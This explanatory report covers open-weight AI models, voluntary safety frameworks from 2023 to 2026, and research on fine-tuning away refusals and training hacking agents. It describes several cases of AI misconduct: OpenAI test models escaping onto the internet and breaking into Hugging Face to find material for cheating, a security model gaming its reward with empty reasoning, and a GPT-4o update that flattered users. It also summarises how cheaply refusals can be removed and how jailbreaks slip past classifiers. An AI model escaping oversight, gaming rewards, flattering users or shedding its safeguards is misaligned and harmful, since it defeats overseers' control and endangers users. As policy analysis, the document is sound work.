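# Open-weight AI models outside voluntary frontier safety frameworks, and the risk of models fine-tuned for hacking

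## What changes when a model's weights are published

Anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight AI model. A closed model stays on servers that its developer controls, and people reach it through an app or a programming interface. Both kinds have become useful for finding and exploiting software flaws, which helps the people who repair computer systems and also the people who break into them. Developers and governments have mostly responded with voluntary frameworks, which are sets of safety steps, such as testing before release, that developers take without any legal duty. In August 2026 the White House left open-weight models out of its own framework for testing advanced models, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The choice seems puzzling at first, because a company can switch off a dangerous closed model but nobody can recall weights that thousands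 of people have copied. Fortune (2026) added that the gap seemed to cover the models that worried Washington most, the open-weight releases of the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The gap may be temporary, since PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed word nine days later that the White House was preparing to include open-weight models.

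### The file and what people do to it

A language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to process text. Training adjusts the weights, which can then be stored in a file. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models that the company released in August 2025. The larger has about 117 billion parameters, takes up 60.8 gibibytes and runs on one data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. Training the larger model took 2.1 million processor-hours, but anyone can download the result for free. Bigger open models need more hardware, which a company can own and an individual can rent.

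Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific review guided by over 100 experts, that most open-weight models are not open source. News reports often use that term for all of them. A fully open-source model comes with its training code and data, under a licence that puts few or no conditions on use. Most developers publish only the weights, and some attach conditions, as Meta does with its Llama models. The difference is important to somebody who wants to rebuild a model or check what went into it, but it has little effect on misuse. The weights alone are enough to run the model and change it, and a licence won't deter people who are willing to break it.

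Hosting a model can mean storing its files for people to download, as sites such as Hugging Face do, or running it on a company's own servers and selling access. Companies can sell access to an open-weight model as easily as to their own. Customers who buy access don't handle the weights and may encounter filters much like those around a closed model, but they can avoid those filters by downloading the weights instead.

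Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, and all later training is called post-training. OpenAI used post-training to teach the gpt-oss models to reason through problems, use tools such as a web browser, and refuse certain requests, including requests for illicit advice. Those refusals are stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, with nothing separating them from the rest.

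Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data or tasks, and anyone who holds the weights can do it. It can be used to improve a model's grasp of a minority language, or to make a cyber fine-tune, which is a model with extra training in finding software flaws, exploiting them or defending against them. The resulting model, called a derived model, often circulates under a new name. Some developers of closed models sell fine-tuning too, but the customer's data then passes through the developer's servers, where staff may spot a harmful purpose. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), an early paper on these risks, notes that removing a filter takes little effort, while adding a dangerous skill requires suitable training data, computing power and someone who knows how to train a model.

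### Controls before and after release

A company that runs a closed model gets several chances to stop misuse. It can test the model before outsiders use it and train it to refuse harmful requests. It can also screen inputs and outputs with classifiers, which are programs trained to recognise suspicious text. In 2025 Anthropic described a system in which one set of classifiers blocked requests as they arrived, a more powerful set checked afterwards for jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safeguards), and staff manually vetted the users who got unfiltered access. If these measures fail, the company can ban the account, repair the model or withdraw it. Bengio and colleagues report that attackers still get past the safeguards of leading models at a high rate. The comparison below therefore sets imperfect controls on closed models against open-weight models, which in several rows have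 no equivalent control.

| Control | Closed model | Open-weight model after release |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Can delay or stop a launch, and the developer can test again later and act on the result | Can still stop a launch, but has to anticipate what others will do to the weights |
| Refusals learned in training | Apply to every request, though some users talk their way past them | Present in the original file; anyone with the weights can train them away |
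| Input and output filters | Run on the developer's servers, out of the user's reach | Run only if the person operating the copy wants them |
| Identity checks | The developer can require them before giving access | Can slow the first download, but not copies that pass from hand to hand |
| Monitoring | The developer can look for patterns across requests and accounts | The developer sees nothing that happens on other people's machines |
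| Account bans | Cut off the user, at least until he opens another account | There is no account to close |
| Patches | Reach every user at once | The developer can offer a new version; the old one keeps working |
| Withdrawal | The developer stops the service | Hosting sites can delete the file; existing copies remain |

Filters, identity checks, monitoring and bans all work on a server between the user and the model, so they fail when a person has the weights and doesn't need that server. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, and a business may well install them to keep its own customers out of trouble. According to OpenAI's model card, companies may have to build extra safeguards of this kind to match the protections around OpenAI's hosted models. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such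 filters as trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

A model's refusals remain in its published weights, and they probably stop many people, since most users lack the skill or motive to remove them. They only delay a determined attacker. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, so a developer can at best increase the effort required. Researchers have been measuring that effort since 2023. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data looks more durable, because an attacker then has to teach the model something new. This may not help much with hacking, however. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether data filtering can limit abilities so closely tied to useful ones, and give offensive hacking and defensive security as their example.

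Testing is the only control in the table that keeps much of its effectiveness once the weights are published, provided that the testers examine the right thing. Testing the model as it ships shows how it behaves with its refusals in place, but an attacker will remove them. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI therefore fine-tuned private copies of the larger model to make them as dangerous as it could in biology and hacking. The company's internal safety group judged that even these versions fell short of the level OpenAI classes as "High" capability. OpenAI was assessing its own model, but it took advice from outside experts on the method, and few attackers could match its training tools. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release. The result also becomes less reliable over time, because it reflects what OpenAI could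 do to the model in the summer of 2025, and the weights will still be around when better data and training methods exist.

Publishing a model's weights differs most sharply from ordinary release in the last two rows. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model then in wide use, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which was being downloaded from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month and could not be rolled back in the same way. Nobody had shown that gpt-oss-120b needed recalling, but the option was gone from the day of release. A more recent and starker example of withdrawing a closed model is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which returned to service on 1 July 2026 after a 19-day suspension over a jailbreak, according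 to *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026) by ThreatCluster, a security news aggregator.

Bengio and colleagues describe deleting an open-weight model from the main download sites as a significant barrier to casual misuse, because many people will give up at the first broken link. But anyone who saved a copy can still use it and pass it on.

### One request, two models

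Suppose someone asks a model for an exploit, which is working code that uses a software flaw to do something the software's owner did not permit. The flaw is in a mail server used by thousands of companies. The request would read the same whether they were testing their employer's defences or planning a theft.

He tries a closed model first. He needs an account, so the developer can link the request to a name, a payment card or at least a record. A classifier then checks his text. Anthropic blocks two groups of cyber requests on its Opus and Sonnet models: those with almost no honest use, such as writing ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", which is work that defenders also do, such as exploiting vulnerabilities. His request falls into the second group, so the classifier blocks it. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* says the company instead sent some suspicious GPT-5.3-Codex traffic to a fallback model.

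A real security tester whose request is blocked can ask for wider access. Anthropic has offered three tiers of it to verified professionals since 6 October 2026, and applicants have to describe their work and supply details for an identity check. A thief may rephrase the request until one version gets through. Even then, the model may refuse, a filter may block the answer, or the developer may find the pattern in a later review and close the account. The developer can also change the filter for everybody in response, and Anthropic warns users of Fable 5 to expect such changes. At each step, somebody other than the user can see the request and stop it.

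Suppose an attacker downloads an open-weight model to help him write an exploit for a mail server. The site that hosts the file may log the download, which looks like any other. He runs the model on his own machine, so no one else sees his requests. The model may well refuse if it still has its original training. He can rephrase the request as often as he likes without anyone tracking his attempts, fine-tune the model to stop refusing, or switch to a derived model that someone else has already fine-tuned that way. Casper and colleagues put the number of open-weight text models fine-tuned to disable safeguards in the thousands. If he rents a cloud machine instead, the cloud company could close his account if it learned what he was doing, but he could take the file to another company. The first outsider with a real chance to notice is whoever guards the mail server, after the exploit has been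 written.

An attacker who trains away a model's refusals still faces two limits. The model must be good enough to write the exploit, and removing its refusals does not give it that ability. The flaw must also still be unpatched when the attacker tries to use it.

### What open weights make possible

Most of what people value in open weights also comes from having no supplier between the user and the model. Privacy is the clearest example. A hospital or law firm can run the model on its own machines and keep its records there instead of trusting them to a third party's servers.

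Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which almost no one can afford, while a small company or a university can afford to adapt a published one. They give legal drafting, medical notes and under-resourced languages as examples of such adaptation, and warn that without this access poorer regions could miss much of what AI offers. The Cato Institute, which opposes restrictions on open models, also argues on grounds of competition and liberty that when people can run a model themselves, it is harder for a few companies or a government to control who gets the technology. According to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a security conference in August 2026 that open-source AI has a "tremendous role" and that the administration wanted to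 support American work on it.

Outside researchers also benefit, because they can inspect a model, alter it and test it until it fails without asking its maker. Casper and colleagues credit DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model close to the best of its time. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) also notes that open availability can make a model easier to evaluate but harder to control. This makes the White House's exclusion of open models somewhat less strange, since a government can download and examine them without the developer cooperation it would need for a closed model. But it can do so only after release, when a bad result can no longer keep the model from being published. Attackers can study the weights too, and Bengio and colleagues note that what attackers find may work against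 similar closed models.

The strongest recent case for open weights comes from security work. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models. This required submitting large amounts of the intruder's real commands and code, which the suppliers' filters blocked because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on their own machines, so neither the attacker's data nor the stolen credentials left the company. The model helped them work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the days they would have expected. OpenAI later confirmed that the intruders were its own models, which had got onto the internet during a test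 and searched for material to help them cheat.

One incident cannot show how often filters block defenders. Based on this one, SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams to test their hosted tools on real malicious material before an emergency and to keep a local model in reserve. Verified access, such as Anthropic offers, may ease the problem for defenders who apply in time and are accepted. Hugging Face did not want other companies to read its account as an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it passed its complaint on to the suppliers.

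## 2023 to 2025: early voluntary commitments and how open models fell outside them

The White House's August 2026 choice had precedents. From 2023, AI companies signed several sets of public commitments on testing and protecting advanced models. Most open-weight models were partly or entirely outside these commitments, usually without being exempted by name.

### Three sets of promises

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from seven American companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Ee and O’Brien, 2023, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies agreed to red-team their models, which means having people attack a model to find out what harm it could do. The tests were to cover biological and chemical weapons and hacking, including whether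 a model could help someone find and exploit software flaws. The companies also agreed to report what they found and to protect their weights from theft. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

Ten months later, sixteen companies signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). These went further because each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025, and to set thresholds in it for intolerable risk. If a company could not keep a model below its thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. Several signatories published model weights and evidently saw no conflict with the commitments. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Meta's Nick Clegg used his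 statement of support to promote Llama 3 as open source, and the head of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates repeated its commitment to open-sourcing its language models.

Seventeen Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* in December 2024. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, Singer (2025) believes the Seoul commitments directly inspired them, based on the language the two share. The two are similar on red-teaming and transparency, but the Chinese companies did not promise to withhold a model that crossed a threshold. They agreed to prioritize testing in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law, but did not list hacking. Singer suggests that Beijing may have seen red lines as too restrictive while it was trying to show that it welcomed AI.

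| | White House, July 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signatories | 7, all American | 16, one of them Chinese | 17, all Chinese |
| Models covered | More powerful overall than any model then released | As capable as the most advanced models, or more so | AI models in general, with extra tests for large ones |
| Testing for hacking skill | Named | Not named; covers "severe and novel threats" | Not named |
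| Rule for a model that is too dangerous | None | Hold it back if it cannot be kept below the company's own thresholds | None |
| Treatment of weights | Protect them while unreleased | Protect them while unreleased | "Appropriate" safety measures for open-source projects |

Only the Chinese text mentions open-source releases directly, and it lets each company decide what is appropriate. The text may carry more weight in China than a voluntary promise would elsewhere. Singer notes that the same industry alliance, which a government ministry guides, drew up recommendations in 2019 and 2020 that became the basis for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. In July 2025, a think tank under that ministry introduced a voluntary safety initiative specifically for open-source models, according to City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter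 everyday business* (2025).

### Five ways of falling outside

In August 2026, the White House explicitly exempted open-weight models from a framework, but the early texts contain only a narrow exemption, in their wording on theft. The 2023 signatories agreed to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property, limit access to staff who needed it, and store the weights securely enough to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release". The Seoul signatories also promised to secure unreleased weights. These duties end when a company publishes its weights, because it has then sanctioned the release. The other duties have no such exception. Red-teaming under the 2023 commitments covered all major public releases of models within their scope, and publishing a model's weights is surely a public release.

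The bigger obstacle was scope, because the 2023 commitments covered only models that were more powerful overall than any already released. The White House listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan as examples of models that a new one had to surpass. Within days, CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the commitments did not apply to models at or below GPT-4's level. Meta had released Llama 2, which was weaker than GPT-4, three days before it signed. CNAS also doubted that the commitments would cover narrow systems without GPT-4's breadth. A model fine-tuned for hacking could fall outside them for this reason, because it may be better at hacking than the leading general models but worse at nearly everything else.

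The Seoul definition is slightly wider, since a model qualifies if it matches the most advanced ones, but it still moves as they improve. Suppose a closed model can break into ordinary company networks in January, and an open-weight model can do the same by October. In January the closed model is among the most advanced, so its developer has to assess and deal with the risk. By October better closed models have appeared and the open-weight model matches none of them, so it falls outside the definition. Yet it is as good at breaking into networks as the January model was, and it lacks that model's filters. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites an estimate from the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed closed ones by six months to a year. With a lag that long, an open-weight model can become dangerous without ever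 qualifying as frontier.

Setting the threshold there was reasonable, because nobody knew what the next and largest models would be able to do, while people had already used the existing ones for months. A low threshold would also have burdened many small developers for little gain. A later Chinese document, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), instead applies its advice to open-weight models that approach or match the frontier in the areas where they could do serious harm. This includes models somewhat behind the frontier and, because each dangerous area is considered separately, a model that excels only at hacking.

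Developers also fall outside the commitments if they don't sign them. No Chinese company took part in the 2023 commitments, and Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original Seoul signatories, though Singer reports that the organisers had approached others. Of the three Chinese developers whose open-weight releases worried US officials in 2026, Alibaba and DeepSeek signed the Chinese commitments but not the Seoul ones, and Moonshot AI was not an original signatory of either.

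Zhipu, now called Z.ai, shows that signing a commitment does not guarantee that a company will fulfil it. At Seoul it committed to publish a safety framework by the French summit in February 2025, and its chief executive, Peng Zhang, said in the official announcement that it was imperative to develop robust safety measures. In March 2025, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by the AI testing organisation METR, included Zhipu among the signatories that had not published a framework. The December 2025 copy still did, although METR had updated the list in the meantime to show that Nvidia had published one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades companies on safety, also found no published framework from Z.ai in evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. Later that year, Z.ai staff helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, but it appeared more than a year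 after the deadline, and much of it consists of recommendations to open-weight developers in general.

METR's December list had five other signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. All of them except Inflection were known for publishing model weights, as was Zhipu. Meta showed that an open-weight developer can write a framework, but open-weight developers kept the promise less often than other signatories, and nobody can withdraw their models once the weights are published.

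A developer's voluntary commitments do not bind the people who download its model. Someone who fine-tunes the weights for hacking has made no such commitments, nor has the site that hosts the result. The Seoul signatories agreed to consider foreseeable misuse when assessing their own models, which arguably includes fine-tuning by others. Protection against such misuse therefore depends entirely on a forecast made before release. Tse and colleagues explain why this forecast is difficult. They divide the people who might misuse a model into ordinary users, skilled developers with one machine, professional teams, and organisations with nearly the resources of a developer. Even if only the last two groups can alter a large model, ordinary users can download the modified models those groups publish.

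Some safeguards also work only while the developer is hosting the model. In their frameworks, companies usually promise to add particular protections if tests show that a model has crossed a threshold. Zhang gives the example of limiting such a model to verified users, which a company cannot enforce once it has published the weights. Tse and colleagues found the same weakness in an earlier general framework written by Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, the Beijing organisation where several of them work. For models in its middle band of risk, that framework relied on checking customers' identities, restricting the API's inputs and outputs, and overseeing where the model was used.

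### How Meta handled its own releases

A company can avoid several of these problems in its own framework because it chooses which models to cover and what to do about them. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 is the most useful example, since Meta was then the leading American publisher of open weights. Meta began with outcomes it wanted to prevent, including an automated break-in to a large, well-defended corporate network and the automated discovery and exploitation of unknown flaws in popular software before defenders could fix them. It then described how an attacker might bring these about and asked how much a model would help.

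If a model would "uniquely" enable one of these routes, Meta classed the risk as critical and would stop developing the model. If the model gave significant help without making the outcome possible, the risk was high, and Meta would restrict access to a small research team and not release the model until it had reduced the risk. Meta could release models that gave no significant help. For an open-weight developer, this is a much better promise than one about filters or account bans, because the company acts on it before anyone else has a copy of the model. The thresholds also concern particular harms, so they can apply to a model that is only second best overall.

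The word "uniquely" reopens part of the gap, because a model that could help wreck a corporate network might not count as critical if a similar tool was already available. Meta itself would judge which tools were similar and whether its tests had brought out everything that a determined fine-tuner could. OpenAI ran a more demanding test under its own framework when it prepared for gpt-oss by training private copies to be as dangerous as possible.

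Companies can also change voluntary promises when they become inconvenient. The Future of Life Institute lists Meta, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the companies that have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as they near a danger threshold. This problem affects closed models as much as open ones, so bringing every open-weight developer into the existing frameworks would have achieved less than their wording implies.

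### Marginal risk

Whether any of these gaps mattered in 2023 or 2024 depends on marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do. Researchers and governments adopted the idea because a list of a model's harmful abilities doesn't show how much risk its release adds. If a model explains a well-known attack that any search engine would find, withholding the model for that reason protects nobody. Tse and colleagues likewise would treat the added risk as minimal when a model only repeats information that is cheap and easy to get elsewhere.

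In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues set out a procedure for assessing the marginal risk of open models, meaning the risk they add to what already exists. The assessor specifies the threat, then works out how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences deal with it. The assessor then gathers evidence of what the open model adds, estimates how easily defenders could respond to the addition, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the research then available was not good enough to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse.

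The risk added by an open-weight release can look very different depending on the baseline, as OpenAI's biology tests of gpt-oss-120b show. Zhang reports that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on questions about tacit laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting. The release looks alarming compared with a closed model protected by filters and account bans, because it offers nearly the same knowledge without those safeguards. It added much less compared with DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which anyone could already download and which performed about as well. Zhang notes that OpenAI's researchers still concluded that gpt-oss-120b could contribute some new biological capability.

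Hacking raises the same difficulty, because the risk an open-weight model adds depends on whether attackers can use a more skilled closed one. If the closed model's safeguards stop most attackers, the open model may add a lot of risk despite being less skilled. It adds less if jailbreaks are easy and accounts are cheap. The White House and Seoul definitions implicitly treated a model below the frontier as a smaller concern because a better model existed, regardless of the terms on which people could use the better one.

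### The NTIA's advice to watch and wait

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI called for a report on powerful models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the US Commerce Department, published the report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. The NTIA considered restricting such models, promoting them, or monitoring them while preparing to act, and recommended the third option.

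The NTIA's main reason was that it did not think the available evidence justified restrictions, though it declined to say they would never be appropriate. It also saw benefits in open weights for research, competition and privacy. It assessed marginal risk by comparing open-weight models with closed models and other existing technology, so that government would not impose stricter rules on open-weight models than on alternatives with a similar balance of risks and benefits.

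The NTIA wanted the government to monitor risks by collecting evidence through research, audits and disclosure by developers, and to keep enough experts on staff to interpret it. Officials would then choose indicators for each kind of risk and set thresholds for considering a change of policy. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government could limit access to its weights or intervene elsewhere, for example by controlling the materials needed for a biological attack.

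The report mainly set out how to choose triggers for restrictions. It did not give a score on a hacking test, or a length of capability lag, at which restrictions should begin. Two years later, Zhang still found no clear mechanism for escalating to limits on open releases, although the NTIA and its British counterparts in AI testing had recognised such limits as among the strongest safeguards. President Trump revoked the order behind the report in January 2025.

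The NTIA's approach of watching and waiting also works poorly for open weights, because a finding made after release can only inform decisions about later models. In 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights (CAISI, 2026). That was fast for a government assessment, but the weights were public throughout. The NTIA's approach therefore depends on setting thresholds low enough to give warning well before a dangerous release, or on using closed models to predict what open ones will be able to do some months later.

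A further objection is that small marginal risks add up. Tse and colleagues, drawing on the International AI Safety Report, warn that successive releases can each look acceptable but together increase risk substantially. This is partly because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. As a hypothetical example, if ten releases in a row each raised the risk of a serious attack by 5 per cent over the previous level, the final risk would be about 63 per cent higher than at the start.

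A developer deciding whether to release one model can fairly argue that holding it back would not undo earlier releases, but a government can make a rule for all models. It could compare each new model with what people were able to do at a fixed date, as well as with the best model already available for download. Tse and colleagues recommend something close to this, a periodic review of whether the cumulative trend has changed the right threshold for release. One drawback of a fixed date is that defences also improve, so an ability that was dangerous in 2023 may be harmless after a few years of patches. The NTIA's monitoring could have accommodated such a review if anyone had set the starting date and kept measuring.

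### Official support in 2025

*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, went beyond tolerating open-weight models and told federal agencies to encourage them. Some of its reasons, such as privacy and academic research, were familiar from the NTIA report. It also made a newer, geopolitical argument that open models might become the standard in parts of business and science around the world, so the leading ones should come from America and reflect American values.

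The plan proposed help such as better access to computing power for start-ups and academics. It also gave the NTIA the job of bringing interested parties together and encouraging small and medium-sized businesses to adopt open models. A year earlier, the NTIA had recommended monitoring such models for signs of danger.

The administration's plan also called for the government to evaluate leading AI systems for national security risks, including hacking, and to assess systems from rival countries. But it described the choice between an open and a closed release as fundamentally the developer's, and it set no level of hacking ability at which that would change.

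## 2023 to early 2026: what experiments showed about fine-tuning

Since 2023, researchers have been running the experiments that developers need to forecast what other people will do to the weights they publish. These experiments cover two kinds of change that public debate often treats as one. Fine-tuning can stop a model from refusing, so that people can use abilities it already has, and it can also give the model new abilities. Removing refusals has proved quick and cheap, while adding hacking skill has taken more work and produced measured gains ranging from very large to almost none.

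Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues at Cisco (2025), in *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report*, tested several models on security knowledge, including a derivative of Llama 3.1 that they describe as uncensored and tuned for offensive security. At both sizes they tested, the derivative scored within one percentage point of the corresponding Llama model on all four tests. The tests covered threats and software flaws but involved no actual hacking, so they could have missed a practical gain. Still, the scores give no sign that fine-tuning added to the model's security knowledge.

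### How little it took to remove refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reported the best-known early result. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, on ten examples for less than $0.20, after which it complied with nearly any harmful instruction. They used the fine-tuning service that OpenAI sold to its customers and had no access to the weights. Fine-tuning also broke the safeguards of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model. Developers had used thousands or even millions of examples to train such safeguards, and a hundred or fewer were enough to undo most of that training. The researchers tested the models on 330 harmful requests they wrote, in 11 categories that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibited, and used GPT-4 to grade the answers.

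When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the two models on popular public datasets with no harmful purpose, the models' refusals also weakened, though to a lesser extent. A company that fine-tunes a model to tutor schoolchildren could therefore make it less safe, and might not notice. Weak refusals in a derived model are also poor evidence of what its maker intended.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, uses these results to argue against restricting open weights. Gomes reasons that hosted fine-tuning has the same weakness, so restrictions on distributing weights would close one route without fixing the underlying vulnerability. The vulnerability is shared, but OpenAI could respond in ways Meta could not. Qi and colleagues told OpenAI before they published, and OpenAI could change its service, while Meta could not change the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded. Still, OpenAI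 had no easy fix, because the researchers got similar results with training data that contained nothing overtly harmful, so screening customers' data would catch only some attempts.

Refusals do not seem to have become much harder to remove since then. Gomes cites a 2025 finding by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) that a few dozen examples and a matter of minutes were enough to remove them. Gomes also points out that removing safeguards takes far too little computing power to count as a significant modification under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines. Under those guidelines, someone who alters a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification is significant.

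### Practising on problems that a computer can mark

To add skill, a trainer needs suitable problems and a reliable way to tell whether the model has solved them. For some problems, a program can check the answers. The model tries each problem many times, the program checks each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make whatever led to success more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it had already worked well in mathematics and programming.

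Hacking suits reinforcement learning because success can be checked automatically. In a capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, the organisers hide a short piece of text, the flag, inside a deliberately vulnerable system. Producing the flag shows that a contestant has solved the problem, so nobody has to read through the attempt and judge it. A model that never succeeds gives the training nothing to reinforce, so trainers often begin by having the model imitate records of solved problems, which a stronger model may have produced. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation.

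The training also rewards only what the program checks. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a security model trained at Cisco that was meant to explain its reasoning before answering. During training, the model began to give correct answers with empty or nonsensical reasoning, because the program checked only the answers. The researchers had to add a penalty for missing or trivial explanations.

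Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, trained a small model for one narrow hacking task. The model starts with an ordinary user's account on a Linux machine and has to gain full control of it, as an intruder might after a first break-in. They used a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, small enough for a single consumer graphics card. Before training, it succeeded in 40.8 per cent of its attempts at 12 test scenarios, with 20 rounds of interaction allowed. Training it to imitate solved examples raised its success rate to 79.2 per cent, and reinforcement learning raised it to 93.3 per cent. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded every time, but each success cost an estimated 83 times as much. With only five rounds allowed, the small trained model succeeded in 78.3 per cent of attempts, compared with 66.7 per cent for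 Claude.

The researchers had kept the test's own passwords, file locations and vulnerable programs out of the training, so the model could not have memorised the answers. But it had practised on the same general types of weakness as in ten of the 12 scenarios. With ten runs per scenario, a success rate of 93.3 per cent means eight failures, all on one type of weakness that the researchers had deliberately withheld. The model therefore failed eight of its ten attempts at that type. An attacker would still find it useful, because the test covers weaknesses that standard courses teach and professionals routinely look for. The experiment shows that cheap training can make a model reliable at exploiting the types of weakness it has practised on, but provides little evidence about whether the same training would make it good at hacking more broadly.

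### Training for a wider range of problems

In August 2025 a team at Amazon Web Services published two efforts to train models in broader hacking skills. Both fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters to imitate successful hacking attempts, without reinforcement learning. Records of such attempts were scarce because organisers of hacking contests often take their vulnerable systems down when the contest ends.

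Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Zero*, dealt with the shortage by simulating the systems instead of running them. They collected 6,188 solutions that contestants in 543 competitions had posted online. One copy of DeepSeek V3, an open-weight model, then played a contestant while another imitated the computer under attack, producing 9,464 simulated records for training. In *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), the same team rebuilt 658 real challenges from a university's teaching archive so that they could check solutions by running them. They trained on only 486 records from this collection.

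Both projects used the same 323 test problems, from contests at three levels. The table gives the percentage that each model solved.

| Model | High school (91 problems) | University (192) | Professional (40) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 65.9 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3-32B after CTF-Dojo | 83.5 | 10.4 | 17.5 | 31.9 |
| Qwen3-32B after Cyber-Zero | 82.4 | 13.5 | 17.5 | 33.4 |
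| DeepSeek V3 | 82.5 | 6.2 | 27.5 | 30.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 | 16.7 | 25.0 | 37.2 |

Training on a few hundred checked records helped nearly as much as training on thousands of simulated ones. Both trained models also did slightly better overall than DeepSeek V3, which had supplied much of their training material, although DeepSeek V3 remained ahead on the professional problems.

The overall percentages somewhat overstate the models' ability, because most of the problems they solved were easy. The Cyber-Zero model solved about 108 of the 323 problems, and 75 of those came from the high-school contest. It solved seven of the 40 professional problems, up from two. Unlike a company's network, contest problems are also small and self-contained, and the contestant knows that a solution exists.

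Part of the improvement may have come from learning how the test works. Zhuo and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model that other researchers had already fine-tuned for software engineering. It scored zero before the security training and 16.7 per cent after it. The Qwen model it was built from scored 10.8 per cent with no security training, so much of the rise seems to be restored performance that the earlier fine-tuning had removed. The simulated records also followed the format of the testing software, which would have helped.

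Zhuo and colleagues avoided OpenAI and Anthropic models in the CTF-Dojo project because of restrictions on using them for distillation, but open-weight models were sufficient. They acknowledged that their approach makes it technically easier to train capable hacking agents, but said they would release their code because they thought open research, with safeguards, would ultimately help defenders.

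### Models trained for defenders

Security companies have their own reasons to fine-tune open-weight models. Kassianik and colleagues list the safeguards on commercial models among the obstacles that keep security staff from using them, along with a shortage of good training data. They collected four tebibytes of web pages and other files, kept less than 1 per cent after cleaning, and trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on the remaining 5.1 billion or so tokens (words or pieces of words). On a test of matching reported software flaws to the types of programming error behind them, the resulting model, Foundation-Sec-8B, scored 72.0 per cent, up from 63.0 per cent before the training and slightly above a Llama model nearly nine times its size.

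The model's other results were weaker. Its score on threat-intelligence questions rose by about four points, but it did no better than before or slightly worse on two other security tests, and its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell from 61.7 to 59.3 per cent. Yang and colleagues later added reinforcement learning, and the resulting model scored 75.3 per cent on the flaw-matching test, higher than every other model they tried, including OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 models.

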